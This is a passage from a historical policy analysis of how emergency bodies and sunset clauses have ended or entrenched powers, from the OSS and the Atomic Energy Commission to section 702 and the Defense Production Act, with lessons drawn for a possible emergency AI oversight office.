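The Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) was originally due to close on 31 December 1996. In December 1993, the Resolution Trust Corporation Completion Act provided the last of its money and brought the closing date forward by a year. Legislators had grown tired of voting for an unpopular rescue, and few wanted to defend the agency spending the money. The RTC closed on 31 December 1995, and the FDIC took over its remaining assets and legal cases.

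The RTC's deadline was believable because the FDIC, a permanent agency, already did similar work and could take over whatever remained. Nobody could argue that closing the RTC would leave depositors or lawsuits unattended. In June 1946 there was no such agency for price control, and the deadline simply removed the controls. Handing work to a permanent agency works best when that agency already has the necessary powers. If it inherits new ones from the emergency body, those powers become permanent.

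### The Office of Strategic Services and the CIA

Roosevelt established the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime intelligence agency, by military order on 13 June 1942. It ran espionage and sabotage from more than 40 overseas offices, and its Research and Analysis Branch studied what the government knew about other countries. No statute created the agency or set an end date for it.

Unlike Price, its director, William Donovan, proposed a permanent central intelligence service in late 1944. The FBI, the armed forces and the State Department resisted because they had intelligence work of their own to protect. Early in 1945 newspapers obtained the plan and attacked it as a scheme for a super spy agency.

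Truman signed *Executive Order 9621* (Truman Library), which abolished the OSS, on 20 September 1945, and it took effect on 1 October. The order moved the research branch to the State Department as an interim service that had to close by 31 December. Everything else, including the spies, went to the War Department, whose secretary was to end those activities whenever he thought that compatible with the national interest.

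Neither arrangement ended the work. The interim service had to close by December, but the order let the secretary of state first move any of its functions to other parts of the department. The War Department's share had no deadline, and the secretary of war could judge when to end it. In January 1946 Truman set up a Central Intelligence Group, which absorbed much of that share, and the National Security Act of 26 July 1947 replaced the group with the CIA. According to the National Archives' *Military Records*, more than 6,000 cubic feet of OSS operational records ended up with what became the CIA.

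Truman had never meant to end foreign intelligence. In a letter to Donovan, quoted by ClearanceJobs, he wrote that closing the OSS marked "the beginning of the development of a coordinated system of foreign intelligence". Donovan's opponents had got rid of him and his organisation, but there was still demand for its work.

Whether this was entrenchment is debatable. Congress openly debated and passed the 1947 act, after the Soviet Union had replaced Germany and Japan as the main concern. Sunset clauses are meant to prompt this kind of new decision based on new evidence. But the decision was easier because the War Department still had the files, the methods and many of the people. It is hard to know whether Congress would have created such an agency without them.

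### Do the closures have a common cause?

| Body | End date in law | Finite task | Temporary staff | Organised opponents | Successor body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War Industries Board | None of its own; the president's power ended after the peace | Yes, war production | Yes, many borrowed businessmen | Weak | None at first; its parent council revived in 1940 |
| Office of Price Administration | Yes, renewed repeatedly | Partly; inflation outlasted the war | Partly; volunteers on local boards | Strong: manufacturers, farmers, retailers | Several; rent control continued into the 1950s |
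| Office of Censorship | No fixed date; the length of the war | Yes | Mostly; a director from the press and officers from the armed forces | Weak; its own director wanted it closed | None |
| Resolution Trust Corporation | Yes, 1996, then 1995 | Yes, once Congress limited which failures it took | Largely; borrowed staff and contractors | Critics in Congress | FDIC, for the leftovers |
| Office of Strategic Services | None | No | Partly; many recruits stayed on | Strong: FBI, armed forces, State Department | CIA, after interim bodies |

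The bodies that closed cleanly typically had a task whose end outsiders could see and staff who had other jobs to go to. The War Industries Board, the Office of Censorship and the Resolution Trust Corporation had both. The Office of Price Administration had them only in part, and the Office of Strategic Services had no finite task, since governments always want to know what other governments are doing. An AI office set up to contain one escaped model could have a task with a visible end, but an office that supervises every new frontier model could not.

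Organised opponents closed OPA and the OSS, the two bodies whose powers survived most fully elsewhere. Opposition seems to remove organisations more easily than functions that other people still want. It also made OPA's closure much rougher than necessary.

An expiry date in the law was neither necessary nor sufficient to close a crisis body. The War Industries Board and the Office of Censorship closed without one, months or years before their legal authority would have run out. Congress kept extending the Reconstruction Finance Corporation's expiry date, and the corporation lasted until 1957. The Resolution Trust Corporation's date worked because Congress had limited its task and the FDIC was ready to take over.

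Presidents both created and closed three of the five bodies without a vote. That fits Lewis's finding that agencies created this way close more often. But a president who can close a body alone can often restart it alone, as Roosevelt did in 1940 and Truman did in 1946.

Five cases can't prove that any of these features causes closure. The table includes only bodies that closed, so it doesn't show how many bodies with borrowed staff and a finite task are still open. All five are American, and four grew out of the world wars, which end more visibly than most dangers. The table also has as many possible causes as cases, so several explanations could fit. The larger counts are a better guide to how much a feature matters on average, though Lewis's count and that of Boin and colleagues differ on whether end dates help.

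Single cases are better at disproving general claims than at proving them. Price's office shows that an agency can close even when it has wide powers, government clients and a fresh mission. The OSS shows that an agency's work can continue after the agency is abolished by name. The lapse of OPA's controls in June 1946 shows that expiry is not always a safe default, since the controls ended although neither the president nor Congress had decided to end them.

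## What does the control of atomic energy after 1945 show?

The wartime agencies that closed cleanly had work that peace made unnecessary. Peace did not end the need to control the work of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, because the bomb still existed and other countries could learn to make one. The project is the closest precedent for an emergency AI body because a few people controlled a dangerous technology that hardly anyone else understood and nobody could uninvent. In 1946 Congress gave the technology to a civilian agency and set up a powerful committee of its own members to oversee it. Congress abolished the agency in 1974 and the committee in 1977, but other bodies took over the weapons work, the secrecy rules and the licensing of reactors.

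### From the army to a civilian commission

Physicists themselves started the secrecy around nuclear research. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Leo Szilard began pressing colleagues in February 1939 to withhold fission results, and by June 1940 a committee of scientists was screening papers before publication. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly, turned to heavy water instead and never had enough of it.

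The army took over the atomic bomb project in 1942 and enforced a rule that each person should learn only what his own task required. The rule protected the project from interference as well as from spies. Kenneth Nichols, deputy to the project's head, General Leslie Groves, recalled telling the air force secretary in 1950 that such secrecy was "essential to avoid interference" and possible only in wartime. Officials hid the project's money in the budgets of several agencies, and the chairmen of four congressional committees passed it without telling their colleagues what it was for.

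The people who ran the project also drafted the first plan for its future. In May 1945 the secretary of war appointed a committee to recommend peacetime legislation. Its members included Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had managed wartime research, and War Department lawyers wrote a bill that seems to have followed their draft. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it in October. The bill proposed a commission with a powerful administrator, who could be a military officer if the president declared a security threat, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

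Scientists from the project's laboratories campaigned against the May-Johnson bill because of its harsh secrecy provisions and the role it gave the military. The White House objected instead to the bill's severe limits on the president's power to dismiss the administrator and the commissioners. President Truman, who had asked Congress for a commission, privately withdrew his support soon after a House committee approved the bill in November.

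A dispute over procedure gave the bill's opponents time. Several senators objected to sending it to the Military Affairs Committee, which worked closely with the War Department. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator, persuaded the Senate to create a special committee instead, held long hearings and introduced a rival bill on 20 December 1945. Truman signed McMahon's bill on 1 August 1946. If the Senate had followed its usual practice, the wartime managers might well have got their own design into law within months of the war's end.

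### How the Atomic Energy Commission worked

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred the Manhattan Project's plants, materials, weapons and contracts to an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) with five civilian members. The president nominated the commissioners and the Senate confirmed them. The first commissioners' terms all ended within two years, and later commissioners served staggered five-year terms. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court struck down a very similar for-cause protection at the Federal Trade Commission in June 2026.

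The armed forces kept some influence through a Military Liaison Committee, which had a right to full information on military matters. If the committee objected to an AEC decision, the secretary of war or the navy could take the dispute to the president, whose decision was final. The AEC could make bombs only with the president's express consent, which he had to give at least once a year. This was a kind of renewal, but the president was also the commander-in-chief who wanted the weapons.

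The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned all fissionable material in the United States, no matter who had produced it. Nobody else could own a plant capable of making enough for a bomb within a reasonable time, and private users needed a licence. Before licensing any industrial use, the commission had to report to Congress on its likely social, political, economic and international effects, then wait until Congress had been in session for ninety days. Representative Clare Boothe Luce said many members were torn between distaste for these "vast dictatorial domestic powers" and fear for national security.

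Congress stated in the Act that atomic legislation would need revising from time to time, but it set no date for doing so. The AEC had a permanent authorisation and no sunset clause.

### Information that was secret from the start

McMahon's first draft would have left basic science free and restricted only related technical information. Legislators could not find a workable line between the two. In early 1946 they also learned that Soviet spies had been seeking atomic information in Canada and the United States. The final Act created the category "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power.

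Information normally becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Restricted data was secret as soon as it existed, even if a private scientist had worked it out alone, and it stayed secret until the commission decided that publishing it was safe. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". Anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could face execution.

Even senior legislators could not get basic facts about atomic weapons. Stuart Symington served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without knowing how many the military had or where it kept them, until he joined Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1971. An AI office that classified its model evaluations could easily leave most legislators in the same position.

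The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened reactor technology to private companies, and over the next twenty years states, courts and independent scientists repeatedly challenged the AEC on reactor safety. They had far less information about its weapons work. The main exception was fallout from weapons tests, which landed in populated areas far from the test sites, where classification could not hide it. The comparison between reactors and weapons is imperfect, because most Americans wanted weapons data kept from the Soviet Union and fewer had reason to object to secrecy there. But the same commission and congressional overseers were responsible for both programmes, and outsiders corrected the commission mainly where they could see what it was doing.

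### The overseer becomes an advocate

The fullest account of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of whether Congress should copy the committee to oversee intelligence. The committee had nine members from each house, no more than five of them from the same party. It became perhaps the most powerful committee in the history of Congress, though the Senate said little about it when debating the 1946 bill and the House did not discuss it at all.

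The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had several sources of power. Every bill on atomic energy went to it alone. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", which meant telling it about decisions while they were still pending. It had about twenty staff, while the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks. If the House and Senate passed different versions of one of its bills, its members also negotiated the final version.

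From 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a form of legislative veto, a procedure that lets legislators block an official's action without passing a law. The Atomic Energy Commission had to put any plan to share restricted data with another country before the committee for thirty days. Congress later added other decisions to the list. The Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, so a new committee could not have this power.

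The committee was fairly passive for its first three years. In late 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, it began to push the AEC to expand its programmes. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal described the AEC as "willing but cautious" in a 1961 study quoted by the Congressional Research Service. One observer credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. By 1960, Green and Rosenthal wrote, the committee had "entrenched and consolidated its position with little opposition from the executive".

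The essence of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy has been described as its "positive sense of mission". Its members wanted atomic energy to succeed and used their powers to promote it. Before agreeing to John McCone's appointment as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the committee got assurances from him that he shared its view of how the AEC should work. He later sided with the committee against the president's budget policy. Craig Hosmer, a committee member, complained in 1960 that there was only a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission.

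This was an unusual kind of capture, because the committee often wanted more than the agency or the industry did. In 1956 two of its Democratic members, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, introduced a bill that would have made the AEC build six pilot reactors. The commission opposed the bill, and Congress narrowly rejected it. Because the committee promoted nuclear technology, it was useful to anyone whose career or business depended on that technology. When Symington joined, he was shocked by how much influence Admiral Hyman Rickover, head of the navy's nuclear propulsion programme, had with the committee and its staff.

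The membership rules probably helped. Service on the committee did not count against a senator's limit on other assignments, so enthusiasts could join without giving up another committee, and no rule made them leave. Holifield sat on it from 1946 to 1974. Other members of Congress knew little about the subject, and they saw one bill instead of the usual two competing versions from the House and Senate. When the committee was united, Congress almost always followed it, even against the president.

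We can't conclude from this one case that specialised committees are captured more often, because ordinary committees also grow close to the agencies they fund. But the case does show why capture does more harm when there is only one overseer. No other committee had both the information and the jurisdiction to contradict the Joint Committee, so for most of its existence its mistakes were also Congress's.

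### Promoting and regulating

The 1954 Act gave the AEC three jobs: building weapons, encouraging a private nuclear industry, and protecting the public from that industry's hazards. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, J. Samuel Walker (2000) argues that these jobs were in many respects incompatible. Walker was the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the safety work, so he had some institutional reason to favour separating that work from the AEC's other jobs. But his account is specific, and it gives the AEC credit in places.

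The first serious test came in January 1956, when a group of power companies applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced type that engineers had little experience with, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts concluded in an internal report that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June, while the application was still pending, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony.

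Another commissioner, Thomas Murray, then disclosed the experts' doubts. The AEC refused to give the report to the governor of Michigan, and it offered the Joint Committee a copy only if the committee kept it confidential. On 2 August the commissioners approved a construction permit by three votes to one, with the word "conditional" inserted because the company still had to settle the safety questions before it could operate the plant.

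The Joint Committee acted as a check here. Its chairman, Clinton Anderson, was furious and ordered a study of whether to put regulation in a separate agency. His staff advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Anderson instead secured a law in 1957 that gave the expert panel a statutory basis, made its reports on reactor applications public and required public hearings. These reforms were the committee's best piece of oversight, but to get them past the AEC, he attached them to a bill the commission badly wanted, which gave the industry a large subsidy in the form of $500 million of government insurance for each reactor, on top of the $60 million that private insurers offered.

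The expert panel proved its worth again in the 1960s, when its part-time consultants were the first to warn that the core of a large reactor could melt through the containment building if its cooling failed. A task force that the AEC set up in 1966 agreed that this was possible. Preventing a disaster now depended on the emergency cooling system, which nobody had tested at full scale. The AEC nevertheless diverted money from research on that system to the breeder reactor, a priority for both the AEC and the Joint Committee.

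In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho ran tests on a simulated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure blocked the emergency cooling water, and about 90 percent of that water flowed out through the break that had caused the loss of coolant. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and withheld information about them even from the Joint Committee. It was under pressure to license plants faster and was asking President Richard Nixon to support the breeder. It hurriedly issued interim safety rules in June 1971, but critics learned of the tests anyway.

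The public hearings that followed took 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. They led to small but important changes in the rules. Walker points out that the tests were a poor model of a real reactor, so the AEC's engineers may have been roughly right about the risk, but by then many people did not believe them. In July 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC had made "a mockery" of the new law on environmental review. That October the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry that the agency would act as a referee and would no longer fight the industry's battles.

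Critics compared the AEC's dual role as promoter and regulator of nuclear power to a fox guarding a henhouse, but safety was not the only reason for ending it. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could license reactors faster. By 1974, according to the NRC, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. Holifield, who had helped oversee the AEC from the beginning, sponsored the bill. President Gerald Ford signed it on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The NRC opened on 19 January 1975, as did the Energy Research and Development Administration, which took over the AEC's research and weapons work.

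Jack Devanney disagrees with the whole idea, and argues in *conflict of interest yes please* that plants from the AEC's era produced some of the cheapest electricity ever and harmed no member of the public. A regulator responsible only for safety has little reason to weigh the drawbacks of its restrictions, and an AI body that existed only to stop models would have the same bias. But those plants ran for most of their lives under the NRC, and serious reactor accidents are so rare that a good record under either agency proves little.

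The stronger argument for separating regulation from promotion is that the AEC's promotional duties gave it reasons to hide evidence, which gave outsiders reasons to distrust its safety judgments even when they were sound. The same worry applies to an AI office inside a department that also promotes the American AI industry, as the Commerce Department does.

### What civilian control achieved

The Joint Committee lost its power soon after the AEC closed. In 1974 the House gave another committee a role in overseeing civilian nuclear energy. A White House file from that year, now at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, recorded that many members of Congress felt inadequately informed about nuclear matters. In 1976 Common Cause, a public advocacy group, called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". The House took away its legislative role in January 1977, and Congress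 formally abolished it on 5 August. Its files went to the ordinary committees of both houses, under a provision now in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code.

Civilian control prevented the army from making its wartime command permanent. It also gave the president, rather than a general or an administrator who could not be removed, the final say over making weapons. But civilians did not keep physical control of the weapons. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the Atomic Energy Commission held almost the entire stockpile under Truman, but from Dwight Eisenhower's presidency onward the military had custody of nearly every weapon. The change required no new law because the 1946 Act already let the president direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. The military still could not use them without the president's authority, but that rule did not come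 from the Act, which does not address use.

Putting civilians in charge did not spread power very widely. Five commissioners, a congressional committee of eighteen and the president made most of the important decisions, and few others knew enough to object. The stockpile kept growing whichever party controlled the committee. Civilians proved at least as willing as soldiers to expand the programme, so requiring an AI body to have a civilian head would do little beyond guarding against a military takeover.

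The successors also became permanent. The Energy Research and Development Administration merged into the new Department of Energy in October 1977, and both the department and the NRC survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s. Their permanence is hard to call a failure, since the weapons and reactors still needed looking after.

The secrecy rules are a more worrying case. In 1979 the Department of Energy won a temporary injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how the hydrogen bomb worked. The writer had assembled it from public sources. The department argued that the information was secret anyway, under a rule Congress had written in 1946 for an agency that had since been abolished.

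## When have sunset clauses ended emergency powers, and when have they only produced renewals?

A sunset clause requires the people who want to keep a power to win a vote before a set date. Congress put no expiry date on the rule that made atomic research secret from the moment it was produced, so officials could still enforce it in 1979 without persuading Congress that it was needed. Even with sunset clauses, legislatures have renewed some "temporary" powers for decades. When powers did expire, it was more often because legislators failed to agree on a renewal than because they decided the danger had passed.

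### How a sunset clause works

Drafters of a sunset clause must choose the date, what happens then, who may renew the power, by what vote, and after what review. Self-interest can shape any of these choices. The Sedition Act of 1798, which Congress passed during a naval conflict with France, made it a crime to publish malicious falsehoods about the government. President John Adams's Federalist allies set it to expire on 3 March 1801, the last full day of his term, because they did not want an opposition president to use it against them.

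Suppose a legislature lets an agency suspend dangerous AI models, and that power expires after two years. If only the agency's right to issue new orders expires, a suspension issued the day before could continue indefinitely. If existing orders expire too, a dangerous model could come back online immediately. If a minister can renew the power by an order that members must accept or reject whole, they cannot trade their votes for improvements. Requiring a new bill would let them negotiate changes, but it would also let the agency's supporters add powers. If the only report before the vote comes from the agency, members will mostly hear the case for renewal.

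### What changing the default does

In the United States, both repealing and renewing a statutory power normally take the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. (Congress can override a veto, but it rarely does.) Suppose each of the three has an independent 1/2 chance of wanting a power to continue. Without a sunset clause, the power ends only if all three favour repeal, which has a probability of 1/8, so it survives with probability 7/8. With a sunset clause, it survives only if all three favour renewal, which has a probability of 1/8. Given the same opinions, the clause changes the outcome only when the three disagree, which happens three quarters of the time in this example.

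The effect compounds over repeated renewals. If each body favours continuing with probability 0.9, the power has a 0.9³, or about 0.73, chance of surviving one renewal and only about a 0.21 chance of surviving five in a row. Yet by 2014 Congress had reauthorised the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry, more than fifty times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2014). The law would have had even odds of surviving fifty independent renewals only if each body favoured continuing with a probability of about 0.995 every time.

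In practice, the three votes are correlated. Members of one party may control all three bodies. Legislators and the president hear the same intelligence briefing and react to the same attack, and leaders can tie a renewal to a budget that legislators are afraid to vote down. A simple model assumes that half the time the three bodies share a single opinion, equally likely to favour or oppose the power, and otherwise decide independently. A power that needs repeal then survives with probability 11/16, and one that needs renewal survives with probability 5/16. The default still matters, but the gap is half as large as it is when the votes are independent. If the three always agree, both powers survive with probability 1/2, and the sunset clause has no effect on the outcome.

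Any opinion that legislators and officials share is also unlikely to be evenly balanced between renewal and expiry, because legislators can fear blame for a disaster just as officials do. If everyone leans towards renewal for that reason, the power will survive however the drafters write the clause.

### Where one majority held every vote

Members of Northern Ireland's parliament almost always agreed to extend the government's emergency powers. In April 1922, amid the violence that followed the partition of Ireland, parliament passed the Civil Authorities (Special Powers) Act. The Act gave the minister of home affairs broad power to make regulations for keeping the peace, including regulations that let the government intern people without trial. It was due to expire after one year, but parliament renewed it every year until 1928, then extended it for five years. In 1933 parliament made the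 Act permanent, although the violence of the early 1920s was long over.

The Ulster Unionist Party won a majority at every election to the Northern Ireland parliament and formed every government until Britain imposed direct rule in 1972. The ministers who used the emergency powers led the majority that renewed them. The powers fell mostly on the Catholic minority, whose representatives could never outvote the Unionists. The government was still using the Special Powers Act for mass internment in August 1971. The British Parliament repealed the Act in 1973 but replaced it with a new emergency law that kept many similar powers.

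Britain's temporary terrorism law lasted a quarter of a century. On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Within eight days, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, with no recorded vote against it in the Commons. The Act let police hold suspects without charge for two days, or up to seven with the home secretary's approval. It also let the home secretary issue exclusion orders barring people, including some British citizens, from Great Britain.

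The powers in Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974 were to lapse after six months unless Parliament approved a minister's order continuing them. Parliament approved every order. In 1976 it replaced the Act with a version that needed renewal once a year, and it passed further versions in 1984 and 1989. The Terrorism Act 2000 then made the main powers permanent.

Members could not amend the renewal orders, so anyone who objected to one power had to vote against all of them or accept it. Lord Shackleton in 1978 and Lord Jellicoe in 1983 reviewed the legislation for the government, but their terms of reference required them to accept the continuing need for it. Jellicoe thought the word "temporary" had become so misleading that it should come out of the title.

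He also recommended a stricter limit, which Parliament adopted in 1984. The new Act still needed annual renewal, but it also expired after five years, and ministers would then need a new bill to keep the powers. This was a good idea, because a bill would let members amend each power separately. The limit worked only once, because the government's replacement Act in 1989 kept the annual renewals but dropped the five-year limit.

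The annual vote had some effect. From the early 1980s the Labour Party, whose own government had introduced the 1974 Act, voted against renewal, and ministers had to defend the powers in public every year. Soon after Labour returned to office in 1997, it gave up exclusion orders and let the power to make them lapse. But that happened only after a change of government, and Labour then made most of the remaining powers permanent.

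In Canada, a similar clause ended two counterterrorism powers when the government lacked a majority. The Anti-terrorism Act of 2001 allowed police to arrest people to prevent a suspected attack and let judges compel witnesses to answer questions about terrorism. Both powers were to expire after about five years unless both houses voted to extend them. In February 2007 a Conservative minority government asked for three more years, and the House of Commons refused by 159 votes to 124. Most Liberals voted no, although their party had created the powers while in government.

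Police had never used the power of preventive arrest, which made it easier to argue that the country could do without it. Letting the powers expire was a decision on the merits, and it is the clearest example on record of a sunset clause working as intended. But in 2013, when the Conservatives had a majority, Parliament brought both powers back with a new expiry date.

### Renewals that changed the law

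Congress has mostly renewed emergency powers by passing new bills, so each renewal has been a chance to rewrite the law as well as extend it. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, expanded the government's surveillance powers. Sixteen of its provisions were due to lapse at the end of 2005, because members who doubted the bill had insisted on an expiry date. That date forced Congress to vote again, and after two short extensions it made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent in March 2006.

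In return, the doubters got a requirement in the 2006 law that the Justice Department's inspector general audit some of the powers. The first audit, in March 2007, found that the FBI had misused national security letters, which let agents demand records without a judge's approval. An expiry date can help legislators bargain for concessions like this even when they renew the power.

Congress gave the other two provisions a new expiry date. One allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, and the other, section 215, let the FBI obtain business records with a secret court's approval. Congress set the same date for a 2004 measure on suspects with no known link to a terrorist group, and extended all three several times. In 2011 many members voted to extend section 215 without knowing that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was using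 it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The House Intelligence Committee had not shared a Justice Department paper explaining the programme with other House members.

That changed after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, disclosed the programme in June 2013. As the next expiry date of 1 June 2015 approached, enough members refused a simple extension that the powers lapsed for a day. Congress then passed a law ending the bulk collection. The sunset clause led to reform in 2015, after achieving nothing in 2011, because members and the public now knew how the powers were being used.

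The remaining powers expired on 15 March 2020. The House had already passed a renewal, but the Senate wanted changes and did not pass its own version until May. President Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of one of his former campaign advisers, threatened a veto, and the House gave up, so the powers stayed expired without anyone having decided they were unnecessary. The law still let the government use them in investigations that had begun before the deadline, so the expiry took effect gradually and mostly out of public view.

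Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a larger test of sunset clauses. Since 2008 it has allowed the government to collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. The government also collects Americans' messages to those foreigners, and the FBI can search all of these messages. The government attributes more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing to this information, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026).

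Congress renewed section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2024, a House amendment to require warrants for searches about Americans failed in a 212–212 tie. The final law widened the range of companies the government could order to help, but extended the power for only two years. The sunset date again gave both sides a chance to change the law, and supporters of surveillance gained more from it.

They could not repeat this in April 2026. Holdouts from both parties wanted a warrant rule and forced the leadership to accept a ten-day extension, which Guariglia (2026) celebrated in *Keep Pushing*, a post for a digital rights group. A further extension ran out on 12 June. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that the day before, the House failed to pass another short extension and left for a recess. Section 702 had never lapsed before.

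The immediate cause was Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a federal mortgage official and loyalist, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, which led Democratic support for renewal to collapse. The Democrats' opposition had little to do with whether foreign threats had eased. But whether a power is safe depends partly on who holds it, and a permanent law would have given Congress no easy way to respond to the appointment.

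When the sunset clause took effect, the government lost its authority to seek new annual court approvals for the collection, but the law lets collection continue until the existing approval expires. Companies still have to hand over messages. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that existing court orders run until 17 March 2027, nine months after the lapse.

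In November 2026 the law's supporters were trying to renew it before the newly elected Congress, with Democratic majorities in both houses, took office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, supported an early renewal and warned that the next Congress would pass "a very different 702". *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (Demand Progress, 2026) summarises a letter against the plan signed by 27 groups. Baratta and the signatories firmly oppose the programme, but Himes's own explanation supports their point, because he wanted the vote held before the people most likely to change the law could take part.

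### The law that has outlived its war

The Defense Production Act shows how a sunset clause can end some powers while others spread. Passed in September 1950, it gave the president authority to put defence orders ahead of civilian ones, allocate materials, requisition equipment and control wages and prices. *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, Bell's study for the US Army's history centre, describes these as broad powers that Congress had to renew annually. In 1953, as the Korean War ended, Congress dropped several of them, including requisitioning and control of wages and prices. Organised opposition to price controls was as strong then as in 1946.

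The powers that remained were less visible to most voters and useful to many companies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2020) records that Congress, which had an opportunity at each renewal, gradually widened the term "national defense", which limits what the president may do. Presidents have used the Act for purposes far removed from the Korean War. In 2023 President Biden relied on it to require reports from companies developing the largest AI models. In October 2026 the Trump administration turned to it to lower fuel prices, though experts quoted in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) were sceptical. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critique published by the libertarian Cato Institute, concludes that a war measure has become a general tool for presidents to intervene in the economy.

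Some of the Act's provisions are exempt from the sunset clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four, including the government's power to review foreign takeovers of American companies and a ban on the president imposing wage or price controls under the Act without Congress's approval. It makes sense for the ban not to expire, because a limit on a power should last at least as long as the power.

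Grabow's criticism is fair, but it does not prove that the sunset clause failed. Congress may have renewed the law because it wanted a flexible tool for managing supply. But it is hard to tell from more than fifty renewals, some for only a few months, whether members ever asked themselves if they wanted such a tool. In the autumn of 2025 the Act lapsed for about six weeks during a budget dispute, and the law that ended the dispute also extended the Act to 30 January 2026.

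### When the power was in another law

Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 had a sunset clause, but ministers imposed the lockdowns under a different law. Parliament passed the Act in under a week in March 2020. Most of it was to expire after two years, and the House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether the Act's temporary powers should continue. The Commons voted to keep them by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. In October 2021 it approved them without a recorded vote.

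Ministers closed shops and confined people to their homes through regulations under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which lets a minister act first in an urgent case and seek Parliament's approval afterwards. The first English lockdown regulations took effect on 26 March 2020, but the Commons did not debate them until 4 May, after ministers had already amended them.

Ministers made England's lockdown regulations under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which has no sunset clause. The regulations had their own expiry and review dates, so ministers had to reissue them. Voting down the Coronavirus Act would have ended measures such as remote court hearings and the emergency registration of nurses, but left the lockdown powers in place. In September 2020 backbenchers tried to use the Coronavirus Act's six-monthly debate to demand a vote before any new national restrictions.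 The Speaker ruled out their amendment, and they settled for a ministerial promise to consult Parliament where possible.

Most of the UK's Coronavirus Act expired on schedule in March 2022, but ministers in England kept the power to impose lockdowns because it came from an older law, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. An expiry date on a new AI law would likewise fail to end emergency powers if officials could issue the same orders under export controls or the Defense Production Act.

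### Texas reviews everything

Since 1977, Texas has used sunset clauses for its state agencies. An agency closes on a set date, usually twelve years after its creation or last renewal, unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. Universities, courts and a few other bodies are exempt. The state reviews agencies created by its constitution but cannot abolish them this way. The Sunset Advisory Commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, prepares each decision.

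The agency first writes an assessment of its own work, including any overlap with other agencies. The commission's staff then examine the agency, talk to the companies and people it affects, and publish recommendations. The commission holds a public hearing, then recommends that the legislature continue, change, merge or abolish the agency. If the commission recommends continuing it, the commission must draft a bill, which the legislature can amend or reject. An abolished agency gets a year to wind up its affairs.

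By 2023 the legislature had abolished 95 agencies on the commission's recommendation, ending 42 outright and transferring or merging functions of the other 53. More than half of the closures therefore left some work for another agency, as David Lewis found for federal agencies. Between 20 and 30 agencies go through the process in each two-year cycle, so there had been very roughly 460 to 690 reviews by 2023. On that estimate, 6 to 9 percent of reviews ended in outright abolition, and 14 to 21 percent in abolition of any kind.

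Those figures probably understate the effect of the reviews, because they leave out the changes made to most agencies that survive. But Texas might have closed some of the 95 without the reviews. Most of these agencies also regulate a trade or run a service, so they are better evidence of whether a review can be serious than of whether a legislature will give up an emergency power.

The process can also go wrong. In 2009 the legislature adjourned without continuing several agencies, including the Department of Transportation, the largest in the state, and the governor had to call a special session to save them. Reviewing everything also takes a lot of work. Beginning in 1976, 36 American states passed broad sunset laws, but some grew dissatisfied with the process, and by 1992 only 22 still used them.

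### When the danger outlasts the law

The obvious objection to sunset clauses is that they can end a protection people still need, as happened with price controls in 1946. Two recent lapses of American laws on security threats let us test this objection.

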